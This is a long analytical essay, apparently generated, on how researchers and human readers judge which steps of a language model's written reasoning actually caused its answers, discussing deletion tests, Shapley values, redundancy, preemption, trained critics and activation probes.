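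Suppose a trace has two steps, and either one alone gives the model a 95% chance of the right answer. The chance is still 95% with both steps and 40% with neither. Deleting one step changes nothing, so its deletion score is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the steps can be added. The first step added raises the probability by 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and the second adds nothing, so each step gets (0.55 + 0) / 2 = 0.275. The TTS formula gives the same result if we treat the other step as the context, since the necessity is 0 and the sufficiency is 0.55.

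With only two steps, the formulas always give the same result, except that the TTS uses absolute values. The table applies them to this case and three others.

| How the steps work | Chance with both / only step 1 / only step 2 / neither | Deletion score, step 1 and step 2 | Shapley value or TTS, step 1 and step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.40 | 0 and 0 | 0.275 and 0.275 |
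| Both are necessary | 0.95 / 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.275 and 0.275 |
| Only step 1 helps | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.55 and 0 | 0.55 and 0 |
| The model can manage without either | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The averaged scores give redundant steps values above zero, but they can't distinguish two steps that are each enough from two steps that are both necessary. The deletion score distinguishes these cases easily. Reporting necessity and sufficiency separately would avoid this problem. None of these scores distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, so a backup step that the model never used can also get 0.275.

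The published TTS procedure also counts only earlier steps as context. The first of two redundant steps has none, so both of its tests give 0.55 and it scores 0.55, while the second step still scores 0.275. With more than two steps, the procedure disturbs all the earlier ones together. If any one of three steps is enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.55 / 3 ≈ 0.18, but the last one has a TTS of 0.275.

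Shapley values take a lot of computation because they treat every step separately, so the number of combinations to test doubles with each additional step. A trace of 20 sentences has about a million combinations, and one of 144 sentences has far too many to test. Researchers can instead estimate the values from a sample of combinations. A commenter on the post objected that Shapley values assume the parts can join in any order, while text has a fixed order. But Gao kept all the text in place and only blanked out numbers. The objection applies more strongly to whole sentences, because a model would rarely write "So 12 pens are in boxes" without having worked out the 12.

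### Backups inside the network

The last row of the table describes a backup that isn't in the text. Researchers have found such backups among the components of neural networks, which they study by disabling one component and observing the output. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this method, like the but-for test, misses redundant causes.

Mueller's examples of preemption include "backup" attention heads. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. When researchers disable certain heads, backup heads that had contributed little take over their function. While the main head is active, it suppresses the backup's effect on the output.

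Disabling components one at a time can miss both a main component and its backup. If the backup takes over completely when the main component is disabled, disabling either one changes nothing. Mueller says this test would find the main component and miss only the backup, but that is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss.

Overdetermination was harder to find. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model in which several components were active and any one of them would have been enough. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component still makes a measurable difference. Written steps may often work this way too, with each repetition of a result making the model slightly more confident. But as the probability approaches 1, each repetition can add less, and contributions below a cutoff such as 0.005 are counted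 as zero.

Mueller also warns that missing redundant causes can bias findings, since networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The same could happen with traces. If a model tends to repeat and check its most important results, those are the ones that will most often look unimportant when steps are deleted one at a time.

### Idle or redundant?

A low score therefore has at least two explanations. The model may not have used the step, or the step may be a real cause with a backup. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, its necessity was 0.1%. They call such reasoning decorative. They acknowledge that a model with several redundant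 routes to the answer would get the same score, and they try to rule out that explanation with a mathematical argument.

Their argument supposes that a model has k independent routes, each sufficient on its own. Deleting a step can disrupt at most one of them, so they hold that

necessity ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/necessity

For a necessity of 0.001, the inequality implies that the model has at most 1,000 independent routes to deciding whether a review is positive, whereas they conclude that it would need at least 1,000, which would be absurd. Two routes are enough for a necessity of 0, because if a deletion breaks one, the other still leads to the answer. The pens trace, for example, gets a necessity of 0 with just two sentences that supply the 12. The bound therefore can't show that GPT-5.4's steps were idle, though they may well have been.

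Basu and Chakraborty also report some very high necessity scores, which would mean that certain models have hardly any redundancy. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88% on the same reviews, and a single sentence from its reasoning recovered the original answer only 1.6% of the time. This is hard to believe for a question with two possible answers, because a coin toss would recover the original about half the time. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% when they asked it to classify reviews without reasoning, although guessing would have scored about 50%. The models probably gave no readable answer in many of these cases, and the test counted that as a change.

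Their figure for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 is also hard to reconcile with the work on minimal cores. They found that deleting a single sentence changed the model's answer on GSM8K 91% of the time. Chowdhury and Manocha, using what seems to be the same model and set of problems, removed 57% of the steps at once, and the answer stayed the same in 94% of cases.

Changing the content of a step can be more informative than deleting it. Mueller similarly recommends artificially activating a network's components as well as disabling them. In the pens trace, we could change step 2 to "So 14 pens are in boxes". If the model then writes "14 + 5 = 19", it must be reading step 2, even if deleting that step would have made no difference. Edits might also distinguish overdetermination from preemption. If the model reads only step 2, changing the 12 in step 1 should have no effect. If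 it reads both steps, changing either one should make "12 + 5 = 17" less likely.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran a test of this kind on chains of two to six lookups. The prompt lists facts about made-up names in the form "The r of X is Y", and the model writes down each name it reaches on the way to the answer. They replaced one of these names with another, cut off the rest of the trace, and let the model continue. They had constructed the facts so that continuing from the replacement would lead to a particular wrong answer. The small model Qwen3-4B gave that answer in 88.2% of 873 cases.

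All the facts were still in the prompt, so the model could have looked up the correct name again. If the researchers had just deleted the name, the model would probably have done so and reached the same answer. So these written steps seem to have been real causes with a backup, and a deletion test would have made them look unimportant.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activations at the written name with those from a run in which it had written the other name. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activations at a random position. The 76.9% figure may be a better estimate of how often the model relied on the step than the higher figure from editing the text, because a visible edit also gives the model inconsistent text to respond to. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached only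 54.8%, and its score fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

School math may be quite different, as most of the changed numbers in Gao's experiment didn't affect GPT-4's answers. This doesn't prove that the model ignored those steps. One commenter suggested that it might detect a wrong number, treat it as a typo, and continue with the right one, which would require processing the step.

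## Do redundancy and preemption explain the steps people got wrong?

Redundancy and preemption explain some of the errors, judging by the few test questions that Levy and colleagues published. Redundancy helps explain why certain popular answers were wrong, but not why people picked those answers over others that were just as redundant. Several of the correct answers were redundant too. Preemption could explain why some steps counted as causes at all, a role the psychology wouldn't lead us to expect.

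### What the psychology predicts

A reader can ask whether a step was a cause and whether removing it would change the target. The table gives the expected answers to both questions. The last column gives the expected answers from a reader who tries to answer the second question but forgets that something else would have had the same effect if the step were removed.

| Role of the step | Was it a cause? | Would removing it change the target? | Would removing it change the target? (redundancy overlooked) |
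|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overdetermining cause | Yes for billiard balls, mixed in stories | No | Yes |
| Preempting cause | Usually yes | No | Yes |
| Unused backup | No | No | No |

The trace test asked about removal, so a wide concept of cause can explain the errors only if readers answered the first question instead, perhaps because the instructions called the right option "crucial". Or readers may have answered the question they were asked but wrongly imagined what would happen without the step, for example because they forgot that the same fact appears again two lines later.

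These mistakes lead to nearly the same choices, as the first and last columns of answers show, so we can't tell from the choices alone which mistake a reader made. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues treated the two judgments as distinct and asked the same people for both. Nobody seems to have asked people for both judgments about a reasoning trace.

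Either mistake by itself also probably couldn't bring scores down to 29%. Each question had one step that passed the deletion test, and a reader with a wide concept of cause would still count that step as a cause. In the stories by Henne and colleagues, people rated necessary causes clearly higher than redundant ones, so someone who judged traces the same way would usually choose the necessary step and get the question right. With billiard balls, people rated the two kinds of cause about equally, so a reader who judged traces that way would have to guess between them. Only a preempting cause, which people give almost full credit, might regularly be chosen over a necessary one.

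A reader who overlooks redundancy would also have to guess, because several steps would look necessary. If k options look equally necessary and one of them is correct, the chance of choosing it is 1/k. For scores to average 29%, all four options would have to look necessary in about half of the questions and three of them in the rest:

0.52 × 1/4 + 0.48 × 1/3 ≈ 0.29

That's hard to believe, because several wrong options in the published questions are remarks like "That's straightforward." More likely, the correct step often didn't look like a cause. Redundancy can make a non-cause look like a cause, but it can't easily make people overlook a real one.

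### The eight published questions

Levy and colleagues print eight of their 50 questions in an appendix. The other 42 and participants' answers to them don't seem to be public. Levy and colleagues don't discuss the eight individually, so the analysis below is original and requires some judgment about when two sentences have the same content.

The last column of the table describes how the model's next sentence began when the correct step was missing. Participants saw these opening words as a hint.

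| Question | Target step | Correct answer | Most popular answer | What the model wrote without the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance class (Q43) | Announces that it will calculate 25% of 16 | 20 − 4 leaves 16 students | Same | Asks itself what the 16 remain from |
| Dance class (Q44) | 16 divided by 4 is 4 | Announces that it will calculate 25% of 16 | Same | Calculates 25% of 16 using 0.25 |
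| Investments (Q45) | Announces that it will write "that" down | Formulas for the two profits | Same | Starts on the jewelry profit |
| Vacuum cleaners (Q36) | Assigns a variable to the starting number | What Melanie sold at three houses | Same | Restates what she sold |
| House (Q02) | A 100% increase is doubling | The repairs raised the value by 150% | A 100% increase would double the value | Turns to 150% of the original value |
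| Download (Q16) | Asks whether Carla loses her progress | Announces that it will break the problem into parts | Carla has to restart the download | Starts breaking the problem down |
| Glasses (Q10) | "Wait, is that right?" | "Okay, let's see." | 60% of $5 is $3 | Starts to state the total cost |
| Sheep (Q12) | Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Seattle has 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many as Seattle | Plans to find Charleston's number |

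These eight questions aren't a fair sample. Levy and colleagues show four where the majority was right and four where it was wrong, all from the 25 of 50 questions on which at least half the participants agreed on an answer. Both dance questions also come from the same trace. Even if the eight were a random sample, a pattern found in four of them could hold for anywhere from about 16% to 84% of similar questions. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that repeated steps never matter, and these eight include several.

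### Facts that appear more than once

The sheep question best supports the redundancy explanation. The target step multiplies 4 by 20, and most people thought it depended on the step stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the same fact appears almost word for word in the problem and in the sentence right before the target. Readers who traced the 4 to the Charleston step, and forgot that it was also available elsewhere, would choose that step.

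Two other common mistakes also fit. In the glasses question, deleting the calculation that gives $3 leaves the next step, which still gives the price of every second glass as $3. In the download question, the problem statement still includes the fact that Carla has to start again from the beginning.

However, the correct answer to the sheep question is also redundant, because the problem and an earlier step both state that Seattle has 20 sheep. The target requires both the 4 and the 20, and the model could get either number elsewhere, but only deleting the 20 changed its output.

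If a nearby copy is a better substitute than a distant one, that could explain the difference between the 4 and the 20, but not the result in the first dance question, Q43. The copy of the 4 comes immediately before the target, while the nearest copy of the 20 is six steps before it. In Q43, the step immediately before the target mentions "these remaining 16 students", yet deleting the subtraction that produced the 16 still changed the target.

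The house question is worse for the explanation because its result is the opposite of what redundancy predicts. The correct step, that the repairs increased the house's value by 150%, is also stated in the problem and in a later step. The popular wrong answer, that a 100% increase would double the value, appears nowhere else before the target. If having a copy made a step unnecessary, the popular answer would have been right. The model can presumably work out that a 100% increase is a doubling without the written step, so this step may have had a backup inside the network. But readers can't see such a backup, and if we allow invisible ones, redundancy can explain almost any wrong answer after the fact.

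In three of the four questions that most people got wrong, then, their choice repeated something that survived the deletion. That sounds like good support until we look at the options they didn't choose. Of the 24 wrong options in the eight questions, about 19 have content that appears again in the problem or another step. If people had picked at random among the wrong options in those four questions, the expected number of redundant choices would have been

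2/3 + 3/3 + 3/3 + 1/3 = 3

This is exactly the number observed. Traces of school math problems contain so much repetition that most of the steps people get wrong will be redundant, whatever the reason for the mistake.

The correct answers are redundant about as often as the wrong ones. The content of five of the eight appears elsewhere, if we count Q44, the second dance question, where the step just before the correct one already mentions 25% of the 16 students. If the rates were the same, we'd expect about six.

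This is partly because Levy and colleagues delete steps of the trace but never the problem, so a step that only restates the problem always has a copy. Half of the 32 options only restate the problem, including three of the correct answers. In the vacuum cleaner question all four options do, so none of them should have mattered if redundancy alone decided which steps matter.

The glasses question is hard for a different reason. Its correct answer, "Okay, let's see.", contains no information for another step to repeat. Deleting it changed a sentence 17 steps later from "Wait, is that right?" to the start of a statement about the total cost. Perhaps removing self-talk from the start of a trace makes the model slightly less likely to stop and question its work later. Or the model may have been almost equally likely to write either sentence, so any small change could have changed which one it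 wrote. Measuring the probabilities of the two continuations would help decide between these explanations. Neither involves overdetermination or preemption, and it's hard to see how a reader could have found this answer except by eliminating the other three.

### Did the target disappear or only come later?

In the vacuum cleaner question, the model has restated the problem and is about to assign a variable to the number Melanie started with, which is the target step. When Levy and colleagues delete the step listing what she sold, the model writes the list again where the target would have been: "So, she sold a third of her vacuum cleaners at the green house." It will probably assign the variable afterward, in which case the deletion only delayed the target.

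The same thing happens when Suzy's stone breaks the bottle and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suppose we remove Suzy's throw and check the bottle at the moment her stone would have hit it. The bottle is still whole, so we conclude that her throw was a but-for cause. We reach the opposite conclusion if we check a moment later, because Billy's stone has broken the bottle by then.

The deletion test measures only the effect on the next sentence. If a backup takes a sentence or two to have an effect, the test will label the preempting step a cause, although according to the table of predictions, removing such a step makes no difference. In the vacuum cleaner question, the list of sales may well be a preempting cause, with the problem text as its backup. Most readers chose the list, which matched the label, but they might have been wrong if the test had covered three more sentences.

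Overdetermination should be different because the other cause is already active, so a test of the next sentence would correctly find no effect. Timing might therefore sometimes distinguish preemption from overdetermination, which the simplest deletion tests can't tell apart. This would work only for backups that the model has to write out, since it can do an easy calculation without writing anything.

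Three other questions may involve the same kind of delay. In the investments question, the deleted step gives formulas for the profits on jewelry and gadgets, and the replacement starts with the jewelry. In the download question, the deleted step is a plan to break the problem into parts, and the replacement repeats the plan. In the second dance question, the deleted step is a plan to calculate 25% of 16, and the replacement is the calculation. Levy and colleagues exclude the step right before the target because the model would write it again, but these examples suggest that the model also writes steps again when they are two to four sentences before the target.

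Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem because their resampling measure counts the target as present if a sentence with a similar meaning appears anywhere later in the trace. Suppose the model eventually assigns a variable in 90% of continuations with the list of sales and 90% without it. Even if the variable always comes two sentences later when the list is missing, the list has an effect of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on Bogdan and colleagues' measure, whereas it would count as a cause every time under Levy and colleagues' test.

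Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the removed content stops coming back, and they would treat the vacuum cleaner case differently again. By their standard, deleting the list once doesn't count as removing it, so we can't infer from the result what would have happened without it.

It's not obvious that a postponed target should count as unchanged. Someone predicting a model's next sentence has good reason to care about the order of events, and Levy and colleagues' instructions asked whether the target step itself would be significantly different. But people reading a trace to find out how a model reached its answer usually care more about whether it would have taken the same steps eventually. They might reasonably say that the list of sales made no difference, and that answer would be marked wrong on the test.

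Levy and colleagues print just the first words of each replacement, so we can only guess whether the original targets came back. Letting the model write another five or ten sentences after each deletion would show whether they did, and it would take little compute.

The second dance question also raises the issue of how much a target has to change. Its target divides 16 by 4 to get 4. Without the deleted step, the model starts multiplying by 0.25 instead, which gives the same number if it multiplies correctly. The scoring model must still have rated the two sentences as very different, although both take a quarter of 16.

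In Gerstenberg and colleagues' terms, the deleted step is at most a how-cause if the outcome is "the model finds that 4 students take jazz", but a whether-cause if the outcome is "the model divides by 4". Readers have to guess which description the experimenters mean. The hint helps because it shows the change in method, and most participants answered this question correctly.

Some of the labels may also reflect the gap that a deletion leaves in the text. In the first dance question, deleting the subtraction leaves the phrase "these remaining 16 students" without an explanation of what they remain from, and the model's next sentence is a question about that. The model still had the number 16, so it seems to have reacted to the missing explanation. The sheep question has a similar gap. Without the sentence about Seattle, the model writes that it will note down the information and then writes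 "That's straightforward" before noting anything. Deleting the step about Charleston leaves no such gap, which may be why only the step about Seattle mattered.

An experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gives some support to this suspicion. They compared editing a name in the text with changing only the model's internal activations for it. The gap between the two measures was 20.2 percentage points for chains of two lookups and 6.6 points for chains of six. So visible edits may exaggerate how much a model relies on a step, especially in easy problems. They replaced names instead of deleting sentences, and their problems weren't arithmetic, so this is only indirect evidence about the labels in Levy and colleagues' test.

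### Topic and position

Readers may have used a much simpler method than imagining the trace without each step. They could have chosen the option closest to the target in the text, or the one most similar to it in topic. The table below compares these rules with the answers. A dash means the rule doesn't clearly favor any option.

| Question | Correct | Most popular | Closest in position | Closest in topic | Restated by the hint |
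|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance class (Q43) | D | D | D | D | D |
| Dance class (Q44) | D | D | D | D | D |
| Investments (Q45) | D | D | D | – | D |
| Vacuum cleaners (Q36) | B | B | D | D | B |
| House (Q02) | B | D | D | D | B |
| Download (Q16) | D | B | D | B | D |
| Glasses (Q10) | A | D | D | – | – |
| Sheep (Q12) | C | A | D | A or C | – |

The options are always listed in trace order, so D is always the closest to the target. D was the most popular answer in five of the eight questions. Topic favors one option in five questions, and in four of those, that option was the most popular. The most obvious example is the house question, where people chose the statement that a 100% increase would double the value, and the target is almost the same statement.

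Position explains two of the popular mistakes poorly. In the download and sheep questions, people passed over a correct answer three steps before the target and chose a wrong one further back. This has some precedent in the psychology of causal judgment. People usually give more credit to recent events, such as the last basket in a basketball game, but they favor earlier events when each event would have been enough by itself. In the house and glasses questions, though, people chose a later step over an earlier one, so a preference for earlier events explains at most half of the mistakes.

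Choosing the closest step can be a reasonable strategy for ordinary traces. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed a scheme for marking which steps of a trace build on which others. Four of them used it to mark 31 traces, with two people working independently on each, and their agreement about the links was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They had designed the scheme themselves, so other readers might agree less. In a later comparison, Lee and colleagues tried to predict such links from how much blocking the model's attention to one step changed its predictions for another. This method did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones immediately before it.

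People who read many traces could therefore learn, correctly, that a step usually builds on something nearby. Levy and colleagues' test removes most of the benefit of knowing this, because the step right before the target is never an option and the correct answers are spread about evenly over the four positions. Someone who always chose the closest option would score about 25%, close to what participants scored.

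A preference for the last option might also explain some of the difference between the two models. D was the most popular answer to all four published questions about DeepSeek-R1's traces, and it was correct for three of them. It was the most popular answer to only one of the four questions about Qwen3-32B's traces, and it was wrong for that one. Eight selected questions aren't enough to establish that this happened throughout the test, but anyone with the full data could check in a few minutes.

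The topic rule can explain why an option attracted people, and redundancy can explain why it was wrong, so the two don't really compete. In the sheep question, both explanations apply, because the step about Charleston is relevant to the target and has a copy next to it. To test whether overlooked redundancy helps explain people's choices beyond topic, we'd need pairs of options that are equally relevant to the target, only one of which has a copy. If readers overlook copies, they should choose both options equally often. If they choose the one without a copy more often, they are taking at least some account of redundancy.

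The replacement sentence would have been a better guide than either topic or position. In six of the eight questions, it restates or returns to part of one option, and that option is correct all six times. This makes sense if the model tends to rewrite what has been deleted. But the rule comes from questions whose answers were already known, so it may do much worse on the other 42. In the download question, the replacement sentence repeats the idea of breaking the problem down, which is the correct answer, but most people chose the step about restarting the download, which resembles the target. They may have looked for a step on the same topic as the target and paid little attention to what replaced it.

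Another possibility is that people expect facts and calculations to matter more than remarks about what to do next. All four popular wrong answers state a fact or a calculation. The correct answer to the download question is a plan, and Bogdan and colleagues found that plans generally influence a model's final answer more than facts or calculations do. But most people chose an announcement in the second dance question, so they don't always ignore such remarks.

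Finally, the kind of target may matter as much as the options. In three of the four questions that most people got wrong, the target is a sentence in which the model stops with a "wait" to question or check something. None of the four questions that most people got right has such a target. If the three targets were placed at random among the eight questions, the chance that all three would be in questions most people got wrong is 1 in 14. This is weak evidence because the pattern was noticed after the fact.

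Such moments are common in reasoning traces. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace, on harder problems than these. When a person says "Wait, is that right?", we look for something that could have made them doubtful, such as a difficult calculation. Most readers chose something of that kind in the glasses question, but the model wrote its "wait" only when the trace began with "Okay, let's see."

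## Can the causal steps be recovered from the text at all?

The text of a trace may not show which steps caused the model's answer. If so, readers would fail to identify those steps whatever their psychology, and we wouldn't need a theory of causal judgment to explain their errors. Explaining the errors by a preference for nearby steps, topic matching or overlooked redundancy assumes that the text does contain this information.

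In a geometry example from Du and colleagues, the model's reasoning includes a remark that the problem may be set up wrongly and a later one that point A may be in the wrong place. The two remarks look equally important, but the first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

### Measuring a step's advantage

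Du and colleagues call this change the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage(step) = P(same final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

The remark about point A has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. To estimate each probability, they had the model continue 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached the original answer. The comparison is with whatever the model would normally have written next, not with a trace that has the step deleted, so the same step may appear again.

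With fifty continuations per point, comparing two neighboring points would reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Du and colleagues therefore looked for stretches of the trace where the probability stays level and pooled the continuations within each stretch. They call a step consequential if they can locate a jump in probability at that exact step and are at least 95% sure that the jump exceeds 10 points.

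Few steps qualify. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, solved math problems with its "thinking mode" off, which makes its traces much shorter. About 1.8% of its steps were consequential on five sets of problems and 2.3% on a sixth. With thinking mode on, the figure was around 0.5%. (A step here is a block of text between blank lines, so it can be longer than a sentence.)

These percentages leave out gradual changes. When the thinking model got a problem wrong, its probability of giving that wrong answer climbed gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. In a gradual climb, many steps may each contribute a little, but too little to count as consequential.

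### What AI judges could predict

Du and colleagues then asked four language models to judge the importance of each step from the text. The judges saw the problem, the correct answer and the whole response, including everything after the step. In the instructions, the researchers defined advantage and warned that most steps have little, because the model was already likely to reach the same answer. Levy and colleagues' readers didn't get an explicit warning about redundancy.

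The measure of success is the area under the precision-recall curve. Roughly, you rank the steps by predicted importance, work down the list, and average the share of steps so far that are consequential. A random ranking scores about 0.02 here because about 2% of steps are consequential. A perfect ranking would normally score 1, but noise in the labels lowers the realistic maximum. To estimate that maximum, Du and colleagues split the continuations into halves and tested how well the estimates from one half predicted the labels from the other. This gave a "noise ceiling" of about 0.6.

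The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the five sets of problems and 0.080 on the sixth. Both scores are better than chance, but the ceilings are about nine and six times as high, respectively.

In another version of the test, which is closer to counterfactual simulation, the judges estimated the probability that the model would reach its answer from each point, and Du and colleagues subtracted neighboring estimates to get the advantage. All four judges scored at about chance. This could happen even if they simulated fairly well, because most true differences are close to zero and small errors in the two estimates could be larger than the difference itself.

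An untrained judge might also miss information that is there. Du and colleagues therefore trained the same four models on measured probabilities from other traces, turning them into what they call critics. How well this worked depended on whether the trace ended in the right answer:

| Traces ending in | Critics' score | Noise ceiling | Accuracy on the 0.5% of steps ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|
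| A wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 | 55–60% |
| The right answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–16% |

The critics reached about half the ceiling on wrong answers but only 10–20% of it on right ones. Part of the difference may be that the consequential step is easier to guess in wrong answers. It is often the step that states the final answer, apparently because the model sometimes makes up an answer at the last moment. Mistakes may also be easier to spot than good ideas. Lim and colleagues' participants showed a similar contrast.

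Levy and colleagues took all their questions from correct solutions, where the critics did worst. The thinking model's correct GSM8K solutions very often contained no consequential steps.

The smallest critic did about as well as the largest. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the text of correct solutions contains little usable information about advantage. That's a reasonable inference, but all four critics learned from the same 1,200 or so responses to 150 problems, so the larger ones may have done no better because they had too few examples to learn from.

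### A necessary step with no advantage

A step can be essential to an argument and still have no advantage. In Du and colleagues' example, a model is working out whether a logical expression is true or false, and one step evaluates part of the expression. If the model had written something substantively different in that step, it might have got the answer wrong. But a strong model would almost always get this part right, so its chance of reaching the answer is near 100% both before and after the step.

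Suppose the model evaluates the part correctly 98% of the time and then always gets the right answer. In the other 2% of cases, it makes a mistake and gets the right answer only 10% of the time. The probability of the right answer before the step is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.982

so the correct step has an advantage of only 1 − 0.982 = 0.018. We could instead compare it with only the *other* things the model might have written. Du and colleagues prove that this difference equals the advantage divided by the probability of writing something else:

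0.018 / 0.02 = 0.90

The step matters a great deal by this second measure, but Du and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments because it's hard to decide when two steps count as different.

The example resembles preemption. The step produces the answer, but if the model hadn't written it on this occasion, it would almost certainly have written an equivalent one. The backup is another copy of the same step, as if only another throw by Suzy could replace her first. In ordinary preemption, the backup is something different, like Billy's throw, and the second measure would also be zero. We therefore can't tell from an advantage of zero whether the model could have reached the answer without the step or was almost certain to write it.

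Du and colleagues say this isn't a flaw, because advantage measures whether a step changes what we should expect the model to do. That's fair, but it means a judge with a low score may still have understood the trace. A judge that picks the evaluation step is crediting something the argument needs, much as people give a preempting cause nearly full credit. The instructions asked about advantage, so the answer is still wrong.

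### Reading activations instead of text

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* compares what activations reveal about which steps matter with what the text reveals.

The researchers first tried changing one step at a time in traces from five open models. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler such as "Let me think...", paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the change didn't meaningfully affect whether the model could reach the right answer. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the model can recover the answer from other steps. They judged success from only five completions, though, so they could have missed small effects.

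The researchers therefore removed steps cumulatively, keeping each removal only if the model still usually got the right answer and might plausibly have written the remaining text. They labeled the steps that survived to the end "important" and those removed in an initial round of pruning "removable", and left out the steps in between.

Next the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a step's label from its activations. Half the steps were important and half were removable, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right about 80% of the time or more, while Gemini-2.5-Pro, reading the full text, was right at most 60% of the time. Removing steps by Gemini's ranking left more steps than removing them in random order, for all five models on both sets of problems.

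The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini because the probes were trained on labeled examples and Gemini was given none. Its instructions also defined a removable sentence partly as one whose absence leaves all later sentences "logically supported", but the labels depend on whether the model can still produce the answer. The evaluation step in Du and colleagues' example shows how far logic and the model's behavior can diverge.

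The result could also be circular, because the researchers had used the models' internal signals to choose which steps to remove. To check this, they trained new probes on labels obtained by removing steps in random order, and the probes were still 75% to 83% accurate.

Those labels can't all be predictable. If two steps can replace each other, random removal keeps whichever is tested last, so no probe could correctly pick the surviving step more than half the time. If a share r of the labeled steps belonged to such pairs, the best possible accuracy would be 1 − r/2. Accuracies of 75% to 83% therefore mean that perfectly interchangeable pairs made up at most about 35% to 50% of the labeled steps. Redundancy could still be common, but the important steps are not mostly arbitrary picks from equivalent ones.

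Two papers from 2026 also found information about a step's importance in the model's activations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that simple probes can predict the importance scores researchers get from resampling. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. Probes could identify which stage the model had reached from a step's activations.

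Much of the information that probes find in a model's activations must also be in the text, at least for a reader that processes it the way a language model does. A model computes its activations from the text, using fixed weights. The probe researchers also had one model read another model's traces, and probes on the reader's activations predicted the writer's labels just as accurately, though the reader had access only to the problem and the trace.

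Even when no information is missing from the text, people can't simulate how a model would continue it. One language model's activations may be a good guide to what another will do, because the models have learned from similar text and probably continue it in similar ways. People have no such guide, so they are like someone judging billiard balls who can see the whole table but doesn't know how balls bounce.

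### Links between steps that people agree on

If a trace's logic revealed its causal structure, the links people see between steps should match the dependencies researchers measure. Lee and colleagues' scheme has 14 kinds of link, such as a premise leading to a result, a plan leading to the step that carries it out, and a statement leading to a doubt about it. But in traces that the model QwQ-32B wrote for competition math problems, the effects of blocking attention to a step didn't predict these links significantly better than the steps' closeness in the text alone.

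Taken at face value, this would explain how a reader could follow every argument in a trace, agree with other readers about it, and still learn little about what the model relied on beyond the fact that nearby steps matter more. That fact is of little use on Levy and colleagues' test.

But both measurements are noisy. Gemini marked most of the links, and it scored only 0.65 out of 1 against Lee and colleagues' own annotations. The attention-blocking results correlated only weakly with those from resampling. A poor match between the two measurements therefore doesn't prove that a trace's logic and its causal structure are unrelated.

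The text does seem informative about which steps are *correct*. When a model commented favorably on an earlier step in a math or science problem, the step was correct 78% of the time, compared with 46% when the comment was negative. Lee and colleagues also found that about 80% of mistaken steps had no chain of links to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. A careful reader could discount those steps. But the links describe the argument, not the effect of removing a step, so they don't establish whether the model's answer was independent of those steps.

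### How much of the readers' failure could this explain?

The AI judges' low scores are weak evidence that the information is missing, because the judges learned from human writing and may share human habits. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments about how likely an effect was, given its causes. When models reasoned step by step, the correlation with people's judgments rose to as much as 0.85. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models also make similar mistakes in everyday reasoning, such as about the relative positions of things, though the most accurate models resembled people less. Neither paper tested judgments about reasoning traces. Still, if people and AI judges both expect a calculation to matter more than "Okay, let's see", both could fail to identify the causal steps even when the trace contains the information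 needed to do so.

The trained critics and probes are better evidence, since training should correct habits that don't work. They can also give us a rough estimate. Suppose the best possible reader of the text would score s% on a four-option test like Levy and colleagues'. Real readers scored 29%, which is 71 points short of perfect, so the share of their shortfall due to missing information would be

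(100 − s) / 71

To estimate s, we can assume that a critic or probe gives each step a score, and that the scores of important and unimportant steps follow bell curves of equal width. A probe that is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question would then choose correctly among four options about 75% of the time. The critics' results on correct solutions look poor beside the ceiling, but they correspond to a score between 50% and 60%, because finding one important step among four is much easier than among a hundred.

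With these values of s, missing information would explain about 35% of the shortfall based on the probes and 55–70% based on the critics. A better-trained critic would lower these figures. The probe results suggest that the critics could improve, although the probes had an easier task because the researchers had left out the borderline steps. The same conversion would reduce Gemini's 60% to about 39%, which is not so far above the human score.

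A third to two-thirds is therefore a reasonable guess, but it assumes that results about one kind of effect apply to another. Du and colleagues and the probe researchers measured effects on the final answer. Levy and colleagues measured effects on the next sentence, which can change for reasons unrelated to the answer. If deleting "Okay, let's see." makes the model write a different next sentence that was almost as likely, a reader probably couldn't have predicted the change from the text. Labels based on such changes would increase the share due to missing information.

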